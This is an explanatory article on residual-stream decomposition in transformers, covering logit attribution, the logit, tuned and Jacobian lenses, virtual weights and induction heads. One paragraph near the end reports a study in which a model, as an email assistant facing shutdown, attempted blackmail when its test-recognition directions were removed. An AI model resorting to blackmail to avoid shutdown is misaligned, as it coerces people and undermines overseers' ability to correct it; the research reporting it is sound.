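# Residual-stream decomposition in the interpretability of transformers

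## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean for a layer to add to it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Because layers change the vector only by addition, its value at any depth is a sum, which researchers can split into the contributions from each part of the network.

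This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's behaviour through its internal computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as reverse-engineering a network, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code, in the hope of explaining known safety problems and spotting new ones.

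### From token to logits

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which predict what comes next in a text. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. It contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

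The model then applies a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key by a dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Then it takes the weighted average of the values, converts that average to the full width of the stream, and adds it at the current position. Older models added a position vector to the embedding to represent word order. Modern ones typically apply position information to the queries and keys inside the attention layer instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,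 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so the stream starts with only the token embedding.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. Zhang and colleagues describe each of its neurons as a read vector and a write vector. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its read vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then scales its write vector by the output and adds it to the stream. Many large models now use a set of smaller MLPs, or "experts", and route each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight Chinese models, describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

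After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

### The update rule and the sum it produces

Write x for the stream as it enters a block. Leaving aside a rescaling step that comes up below, the block does two things:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Substituting the rule into itself, block after block, gives the final stream as

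x₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + … + Aₙ + Mₙ

where x₀ is the embedding and A and M are the vectors that each attention layer and each MLP layer wrote. This is an identity and involves no approximation. It does not make the network linear, though. M₂ is a nonlinear function of a stream that already contains A₁, M₁ and A₂, so the terms add up neatly at the end while depending on one another along the way.

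The attention terms split further, into one term per head. Textbooks tend to hide this. In the usual presentation, the layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix W. Elhage and colleagues cut W into blocks of columns, one block per head. For two heads with results r₁ and r₂, multiplying the stacked vector by W gives exactly

W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

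so each head has its own output matrix and adds its own vector, whatever the other heads in the layer are doing. Engineers prefer the single large multiplication because it runs faster.

In a small example with invented numbers, a model has a four-dimensional stream, two heads and an MLP with one neuron. The embedding is (1, 0, 2, 0). Head 1 produces the result (1, 2), and its columns of W are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so it writes (0, 1, 0, 2). Head 2 produces (3, −1), and its columns are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), so it writes (3, 0, −1, 0). The stream is now (4, 1, 1, 2). The dot product of the stream with the neuron's read vector, (1, 0, 0, −1), is 4 − 2 = 2, which passes through unchanged because it is positive. The neuron then multiplies its write vector, (−½, 0, 0, ½), by 2 and adds the result, (−1, 0, 0, 1), to the stream.

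| Source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| Head 1 | (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| Head 2 | (3, 0, −1, 0) |
| MLP neuron | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Final stream | (3, 1, 1, 3) |

If the unembedding row for the token "mat" is (0, 1, 0, 1), its logit is 1 + 3 = 4.

Ablating a component means removing its output, or replacing it with an average, and running the rest of the model to see what changes. In the same example, head 1's vector contributes 3 of the 4 points in the logit for "mat", but removing it lowers the logit only from 4 to 2, because the neuron's input rises from 2 to 4 and its output doubles. Ablation therefore measures a component's direct contribution together with every change its removal causes downstream.

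### Reads, writes and the room they share

Matrix multiplication is linear, so multiplying the sum of two vectors by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector separately and adding the results. Components read from the stream through one matrix and write to it through another. Reading the whole stream is therefore the same as reading everything that earlier components wrote separately and adding the results. Most of the methods that follow depend on this property.

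A subspace is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few directions, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In the example, head 1 can only write vectors of the form (0, a, 0, b), and its output matrix has rank two. Head 1 shares no direction with head 2. Real heads typically have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has thousands. As Elhage and colleagues point out, two heads can therefore easily write to disjoint subspaces and never interact.

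Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons do this. These neurons have write vectors that point nearly opposite to their read vectors, which would remove the information they have just read. The neuron in the example works this way, reading the difference between the first and fourth coordinates and then writing a change that makes that difference zero.

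The rescaling step is layer normalisation. Before each layer reads the stream, the model copies it, subtracts the average of the copy's coordinates, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the whole vector by a single number that depends on everything in the stream, and how much this matters is disputed. Popular accounts sometimes get the placement of normalisation wrong. McCormick, in the otherwise helpful tutorial *Patterns and Messages*, writes that the normalisation blocks "interrupt" the stream, but in the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, they act only on what each layer reads and leave the stream itself unchanged.

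The residual stream seems to have too few dimensions for all the information that layers pass through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do those in the later layers. The proposed explanation is superposition. A space of a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are *nearly* perpendicular, so a network could store more features than it has dimensions if it tolerated slight interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), part of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* series of interpretability papers, explored the idea in models small enough to understand fully. Barez and colleagues still class it as a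 hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as expected under superposition, but other researchers have shown that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### Axes that should not matter, and do

In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no particular meaning. Suppose someone rotates every vector that components write to the stream, and applies the reverse rotation whenever a component reads from it. Each component then reads the same values as before, so the model computes the same function even though all the coordinates have changed. The stream therefore has no "privileged basis", or set of axes that the architecture singles out. The neurons inside an MLP layer do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

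In trained transformers, the coordinate axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 dimensions. They also measured the activations' kurtosis, a statistic for how extreme a distribution's outliers are, which should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. The trained model's value was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

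They then tested possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalisation treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with a version that does not, but the outliers remained. They also considered rounding errors in computer arithmetic, but rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. They did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause.

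In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) climbed past 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, and for a model of that size this is hard to dispute.

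Adam may be only part of the explanation in larger models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports architectural changes that make activations much smaller while training still uses Adam, and it argues that networks use outliers to rescale other activations. *S2D* (2026) disputes that outliers are useful, citing earlier work in which rotating the training basis removed them without hurting performance. These positions may be compatible, because a network might need to rescale its activations without needing the large values to be on particular axes. The effect may also fade as training methods change. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), which studies coordinates inside attention heads, predicts that the newer optimizer Muon does not favor particular axes, and DeepSeek used Muon for *DeepSeek-V4*. The rotation argument still holds for what the network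 computes, but it does not predict which of the many equivalent sets of weights training will find.

### Where the design came from

Elhage and colleagues trace the residual stream, which was not invented for interpretability, to work in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group on LSTMs (recurrent networks with a memory cell) and highway networks, and then to ResNets, the image-recognition networks that made the plain additive form standard. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *mHC* that the additive form is attractive because the signal from an early layer reaches a late one unmodified, which keeps the training of very deep networks stable. The word "residual" refers to what a layer learns, the difference between its input and the desired output. McCormick admits to having long dismissed the residual stream as a trick that makes training work better.

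Elhage and colleagues introduced a view of the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers pass information. They study the connections between components more than the contents of the stream, and they acknowledge that most of the mathematics was already known. The transformer's stream is unusually clean, since even ResNets apply nonlinear functions to theirs.

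Some recent models no longer follow the plain rule. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer, using the method from Xie and colleagues. If X holds all the streams, the update is

new X = B X + C F(A X)

where F is the layer, A combines the streams into its input, C spreads its output back over them, and B mixes them. One can still unroll this into a sum, but each term now carries the product of all the later B matrices, and those depend on the input. The method requires every row and column of B to add up to one. Without that constraint, Xie and colleagues found, the mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model. A different design, attention residuals, appears in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). There, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, each layer takes a learned weighted mixture of earlier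 outputs in place of their fixed sum.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, deleted the streams in pairs, and then restored one of each pair. Restoring one stream undid, on average, between 58 and 84 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, depending on the pair. The streams therefore overlap considerably but are not copies, and the model could rely more on one stream than on another with very similar contents.

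## How does the sum show which component produced an answer?

The final stream is a sum, and each logit is the dot product of that stream with one row of the unembedding matrix, so each logit is a sum too. In the small example above, head 1 supplies 3 of the 4 points for "mat" and the neuron supplies the other. Researchers call this way of dividing up a logit "direct logit attribution". It takes only a single run of the model and one multiplication per component.

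### Splitting a logit into shares

The small example left out the layer normalisation that comes just before the unembedding. With it, the logit of a token t is

logit(t) = u · (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ) / s

where c₀ is the embedding, the other c's are the vectors that components wrote, and u is the unembedding row for t, adjusted for the parts of the normalisation that fold into neighbouring weights. (There is also a constant that is the same for every prompt and belongs to no component.) The difficulty is s, the spread of the final stream's coordinates, which depends on all the c's together. The usual solution is to run the model, record s, and treat it as fixed from then on. Component i then has the share u · cᵢ / s, and the shares add up exactly to the logit. This is harmless for describing what happened in that run. It matters once someone asks what would have happened without a component,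 because s would have changed as well.

A single logit means little by itself, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually split the difference between two candidate answers, using the difference between their unembedding rows in place of u. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a logit 3.0 higher than "Rome", which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely. With invented numbers, the shares might be:

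| Component | Share of the difference |
|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0.2 |
| Head A | 3.1 |
| Head B | −0.9 |
| MLP | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.0 |

The 3.1 means that head A wrote a vector pointing towards "Paris" and away from "Rome", but it does not show where head A got the answer. An earlier MLP may have looked up the capital at the position of "France", and head A may only have moved the result to the final position. That MLP would get no share, because it wrote to the stream at a different position. Attribution can also miss components that write at the final position. In the small example, head 2 has a share of zero in the logit for "mat", yet removing it lowers the logit from 4 to 3, because the neuron switches on only when it receives head 2's output.

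Head B contributes −0.9, which favours "Rome". This could be a mistake, or head B could be cancelling part of what head A wrote. Removing head B would not necessarily raise the difference to 3.9, since s would change and later layers often compensate for a missing component. The MLP's 0.6 is a total over all its neurons, so it could be the sum of +4.0 from some neurons and −3.4 from others. The embedding's 0.2 can reflect only which city tends to follow the word "is", because the embedding carries no information from other positions.

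All four numbers also depend on the choice of "Rome" as the alternative. A component that promotes capital cities in general would raise both logits about equally and score close to zero, even if the model would not have named a city without it.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The researchers first traced the task of predicting an acronym's third letter to a few attention heads. They then searched automatically for inputs that the model got wrong, and found that it failed especially often when the third letter should have been A or S. When they split the logit difference on those inputs among all the heads, most of the error came from head 10 of layer 10, which was one of the few they had already identified.

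### When a later head erases what an earlier one wrote

If one head writes a vector and a later head writes its negative, the two cancel in the final stream. Attribution still gives both heads a share, and these shares can be large and opposite if the vector points towards a candidate answer. Someone who looks only at the first head would conclude that it helped produce the answer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. To follow what happens to a component's output b after it enters the stream, they measured how much of it remains in the stream a at each later point:

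projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (2, 5), the ratio is 1, so the output is fully present. If another head then writes (−1.8, 0), the ratio falls to 0.1. The ratio does not show which component wrote what, because anything other components write along the same direction also counts towards it.

The ratio for one unusual head in the first layer rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the residual stream, stayed there through the second layer, and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91 per cent of the first-layer head's output.

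These heads might have written in that direction even without the first head's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading what the first head wrote.

Across 30 samples of training text, the first head's share of the logit difference between the model's top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' share. On average, these later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent contribution.

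The researchers then wrote prompts to exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and attribution assigned a substantial share of this difference to the first-layer head. But when they fed that head unrelated text, its share hardly changed. The head pushed towards "bottom" regardless of its input, so it could not have been using the cupboard sentence to work out the answer. The shares of the four other heads with the largest shares on each prompt changed a great deal when those heads received unrelated text.

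This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the answer words because they aligned with the head's output. The study therefore shows that attribution can mislead in this way, but not how often it does. Janiak and colleagues advise averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push tends to cancel out, and combining attribution with patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Inspecting the weights can also help identify cases where attribution might mislead. Elhage and colleagues noticed attention heads that attend mainly to the current position and write back many of the directions they read with the sign reversed. They cautioned that such heads might delete information only under certain conditions.

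### Reading the stream midway

Attribution divides up the finished sum. A different approach is to stop partway through the network and decode the sum so far. In the "Paris" example, if the two heads come before the MLP, the running total just before the MLP is 0.2 + 3.1 − 0.9 = 2.4 in favour of "Paris", using the same s. Doing this for every word in the vocabulary, with s recalculated from the unfinished stream, gives the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Its formula is

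logit lens(h) = W norm(h)

where h is the stream at some layer, norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. In effect, it assumes that all later layers write nothing.

On GPT-2, the logit lens's guesses moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, but on several other models the results were poor. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, they also found a systematic bias towards some words. The bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final predictions of a small model and a much larger one from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

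They identified two causes. Later layers may write something far from zero on average, so leaving them out puts the stream somewhere the unembedding never normally sees. Layers may also represent the same information in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = W norm(A h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias and gave better predictions at every depth, in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

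The tuned lens has a weakness because it is trained to predict the model's final answer. It can learn to do so from any information that correlates with that answer, even if the model has not computed the answer yet.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed a lens that does not try to predict the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked what a small change to the stream at a middle layer would do to the final stream. The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with one entry for each pair of coordinates. They averaged it over a thousand text samples:

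J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Since t′ can be any position from t onwards, the lens picks up words the model might produce later as well as the next one. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Averaging separates a concept from the model's particular use of it. On a prompt about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a push towards "spider" raises the logit of "8". In most other texts, the same push doesn't raise "8" but tends to make the word "spider" more likely at some point. Averaging over unrelated texts keeps this general effect and dilutes the one specific to the prompt. In the paper's tests, averaging over ten texts was enough to beat both older lenses.

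*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replace it.

A word on a list does not prove that the model uses the concept, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the stream. The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the stream. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream and changed nothing else, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54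 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the middle step worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8", so the swap probably isn't changing the answer directly through some "8" contained in the "spider" direction.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these word directions. About 25 directions are active at any one point, and they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions would. To test how much this small part matters, they estimated a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of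 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space values fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space too.

Some tasks hardly use the J-space. Removing its most active directions across a wide band of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's score on two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely changed its performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

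The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Broadcasting is the part of the comparison that bears most directly on the residual stream. In the middle layers, MLPs respond to J-space directions about ten times as strongly as to random directions.

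The swaps often fail. When the researchers made the same kind of swap in questions that use one concept in different ways (the capital, language or continent of France, for example), the model gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly. The lens can also name only concepts that have a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this noise reflects the model itself or a flaw in the lens.

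Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the company invited outside experts to comment. One, an interpretability researcher, reproduced several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found the swaps on multi-step questions convincing. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but sees the J-space as only a rough approximation to it, and not as privileged over other ways of finding the same directions. On the paper's benchmarks, versions of the lens that use only a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement seems to come from including later words. The reviewer would use the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and other methods to confirm them.

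The reviewer was more doubtful about experiments in which the model writes at length. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13, and the rate at which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The researchers concluded that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. The reviewer objected that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing the words, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment shows that the directions matter, but it cannot separate the effect of silently recognising the test from the effect of writing about it.

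The logit lens and the tuned lens are worse than the Jacobian lens at finding unstated steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer, as one would expect from its training target. In early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input. The logit lens did better, finding much of what the Jacobian lens found, though mostly in later layers. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which its inventors regard as a good sign because they wanted to see the steps before the answer.

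### Contents or contributions

All three lenses decode the whole stream at once. Elhage and colleagues had focused on the connections between components because they expected the stream itself to be unusually hard to interpret. The Jacobian lens shows that this was too pessimistic for one important part of the stream, the J-space. But most of the stream's variance lies outside the J-space, where the lens is of little use.

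A lens also doesn't show where the contents came from. Gurnee and colleagues say that they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The sum offers a starting point because J is a fixed matrix, so multiplying the stream by J gives the same result as multiplying each component's output by J and adding up the results. The score for "spider" at layer 22 therefore splits into shares, just as a logit does, and the largest shares point to the components that wrote it. Like a logit's shares, these leave out whatever the writing components had read from earlier ones. Tracing that requires following the connections between components through the weights.

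## How does multiplying out the layers reveal circuits that span several of them?

Elhage and colleagues trace where a component got its input by multiplying weight matrices. If one component writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later one reads from it through a matrix R, the product RW gives the effect of the first on the second, as though they were directly connected. They call the entries of this product "virtual weights".

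In the small example from earlier, the neuron's read vector is (1, 0, 0, −1). Multiplying it by head 1's output matrix gives the virtual weights (0, −1), so the first entry of head 1's result doesn't affect the neuron's input, and the second is subtracted from it. The virtual weights from head 2 are (1, 0). The two heads' results were (1, 2) and (3, −1), so head 1 contributes −2 to the neuron's input and head 2 contributes 3. The embedding contributes 1, and the total is 2, as before.

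Virtual weights connect any two layers, because the layers in between only add to the stream. They are the same for every prompt, since they depend only on the trained weights. Elhage and colleagues worked them out for small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, ignoring biases and layer normalisation. In such a model, the weights can be multiplied all the way from the input tokens to the logits.

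### From no layers to one

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it:

logits = U E t

A transformer with no layers computes its output as UEt, where t is a vector with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else, E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. The product UE has one entry for every pair of tokens, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, or which token tends to follow which. The same term appears in every larger transformer as the "direct path" from embedding to unembedding. In larger transformers, other paths predict much of what follows from general rules of grammar, and the direct path often handles patterns those rules miss, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

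With one attention layer, each head adds something to this. Write xⱼ for the stream at position j, V and O for the head's value and output matrices, and Aᵢⱼ for its attention weight from position i to position j. The head's output at i is then the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ. Substituting the embeddings for x and applying the unembedding gives

logits at i = U E tᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ (U O V E) tⱼ

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i. The first term is the direct path, and each head supplies one further path. Elhage and colleagues call this step, which turns a product of layers into a sum of end-to-end routes, "path expansion".

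Only the attention weights keep the formula from being linear in the tokens, because they come from a softmax over scores that depend on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. They record every head's attention weights in the first run and hold the weights at those values in the second, which makes the logits an exactly linear function of the tokens. This "frozen attention" fully describes what each head moved on that text, but doesn't explain why it attended where it did.

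### Where a head attends and what it copies

That second question has its own matrix. A head's score for attending from position i to position j is, up to a constant,

score = tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) tⱼ

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The product in brackets is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product U O V E in the previous formula is the OV circuit, which determines how a token changes the logits once the head attends to it. Each has one entry for every pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

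Together, the two circuits describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call "skip-trigrams", made up of an earlier token, the current token, and the next token that becomes more likely. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the logit of whatever token they attended to. Some of these heads handled a quirk of the tokenizer, which keeps " Ralph" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

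The same analysis exposes mistakes the model makes. A head that helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit links "keep" with the current token and its OV circuit links "keep" with the next one, but the head cannot make the next token depend on the current one. Elhage and colleagues could therefore predict this error from the weights. They compare understanding these models to understanding a large database, in which any entry is easy to look up but there are far too many to remember.

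### Two layers

Let H₁ stand for everything the first layer's heads do under frozen attention, and H₂ for the second layer's. Each layer passes on its input and adds its own output, so the model is a product:

logits = U (I + H₂) (I + H₁) E t

where I leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives

U E t + U H₁ E t + U H₂ E t + U H₂ H₁ E t

With 12 heads in each layer, the first term is the direct path, the middle two contain 24 paths through a single head, and the last contains 144 paths through one head in each layer, for a total of 169. A path has 13 options at each layer, one for each head and one for skipping the layer, so twelve such layers would have 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

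A path through two heads behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the path copies information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call these combinations "virtual attention heads". They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already copy information from that position.

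The expansion of the logits holds the attention fixed, so it leaves out the most important difference between one layer and two, which is that the second layer's attention scores depend on what the first layer wrote. The scores can be expanded in the same way, because the queries and keys are also linear in the stream. A second-layer head's query and key are each a sum of 13 terms, one from the embedding and one from each of the 12 first-layer heads. Each score is therefore also a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

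A later head can thus use an earlier head's output in three ways:

- In **Q-composition**, it reads the output into its query, which changes what it attends to from the current position.
- In **K-composition**, it reads the output into a key at some earlier position, which changes which queries match that position.
- In **V-composition**, it reads the output into a value, which changes what it copies. This is what creates a virtual attention head.

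### A score for composition

To find the pairs of heads that use each other's output, Elhage and colleagues measure how large the virtual weights are compared with the matrices that produce them:

composition score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. W is the earlier head's OV matrix, the product of its O and V. R depends on the kind of composition:

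| Kind | R, from the later head |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | KᵀQ |
| K-composition | QᵀK |
| V-composition | OV |

In the small example, R is the neuron's read vector and W is head 1's output matrix. Both have norm √2, and their product (0, −1) has norm 1, so the score is 0.5. A neuron that read only the first coordinate would score 0, because head 1 never writes there. A neuron that read only the fourth coordinate would score 0.71.

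Low scores can still matter, because a score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one and to line up perfectly. Two matrices of rank 64 that use exactly the same directions, all equally strongly, score only 1/8. Random matrices typically score about 1/√768, or 0.036, in a stream of 768 dimensions, the width of these models. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected by chance. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored below chance, which means they interact less than random matrices would. The clear exception was K-composition between one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads.

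### An induction head on one phrase

Those second-layer heads are "induction heads", which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "The Dursleys", which the tokenizer splits into "The", " D", "urs" and "leys". Much later, the tokens "The", " D", "urs" appear again, and the model has to predict the next one.

1. **The write.** Back at the first "leys", the first-layer head attends to the token before it and copies information about "urs" into the stream. The stream at that position now holds "leys" from the embedding and "urs" from the head, largely in different subspaces.
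2. **The shifted key.** The induction head computes its key from the subspace that the first head wrote to. Its key at "leys" therefore represents "urs", the token one place earlier.
3. **The match.** At the second "urs", the induction head's query represents the current token, "urs". This matches the key at the first "leys", so the head attends there.
4. **The copy.** The head's OV circuit takes the token at the position it attends to, "leys", and raises its logit.

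The match depends on a single term in the expansion of the attention score. If e is the embedding of "urs", the term is

eᵀ (QᵀK) (OV) e

where Q and K belong to the induction head, and O and V to the previous-token head. This is K-composition, and it needs two layers because the first head has to write before the second can read. When there is no earlier match, the induction head attends to the start of the text and has little effect.

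Attention patterns alone would not have revealed this circuit. In them, the first head seems only to attend to the previous token, and the second seems to pick out the next token in advance, but the weights connecting the two heads explain how the second does this.

### Testing the explanation

If induction heads work this way, the particular tokens should not matter. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

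They also used eigenvalues to test this explanation against the weights. The explanation requires the QK term above to match a token with itself, and the OV circuit to raise the logit of the token it reads. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but those of the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive in both circuits. These heads first stood out for their strong K-composition, but that score measures only the size of a connection and not its sign, so a high score did not guarantee positive eigenvalues.

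Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and rely on the measure partly because it agreed with their inspection of individual heads.

A third test asked whether it was safe to ignore the 144 virtual heads. Each one might be unimportant while all of them together mattered. A researcher cannot simply switch them off, because they exist only in the expanded equation, so the test runs the model several times:

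1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save what each head outputs, but add zero to the stream in its place. The loss (the model's prediction error) now reflects the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, and this time add the outputs saved in step 2. The heads in step 2 read only embeddings, so these outputs contain only paths through one head. Save the new outputs for the next round.

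Each further run adds paths that are one head longer, and the drop in loss measures their contribution. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the loss very little, and most of the reduction from single-head paths came from heads in the second layer. The attention patterns stay frozen throughout, so this result concerns only V-composition. The K-composition behind induction heads is already built into those patterns.

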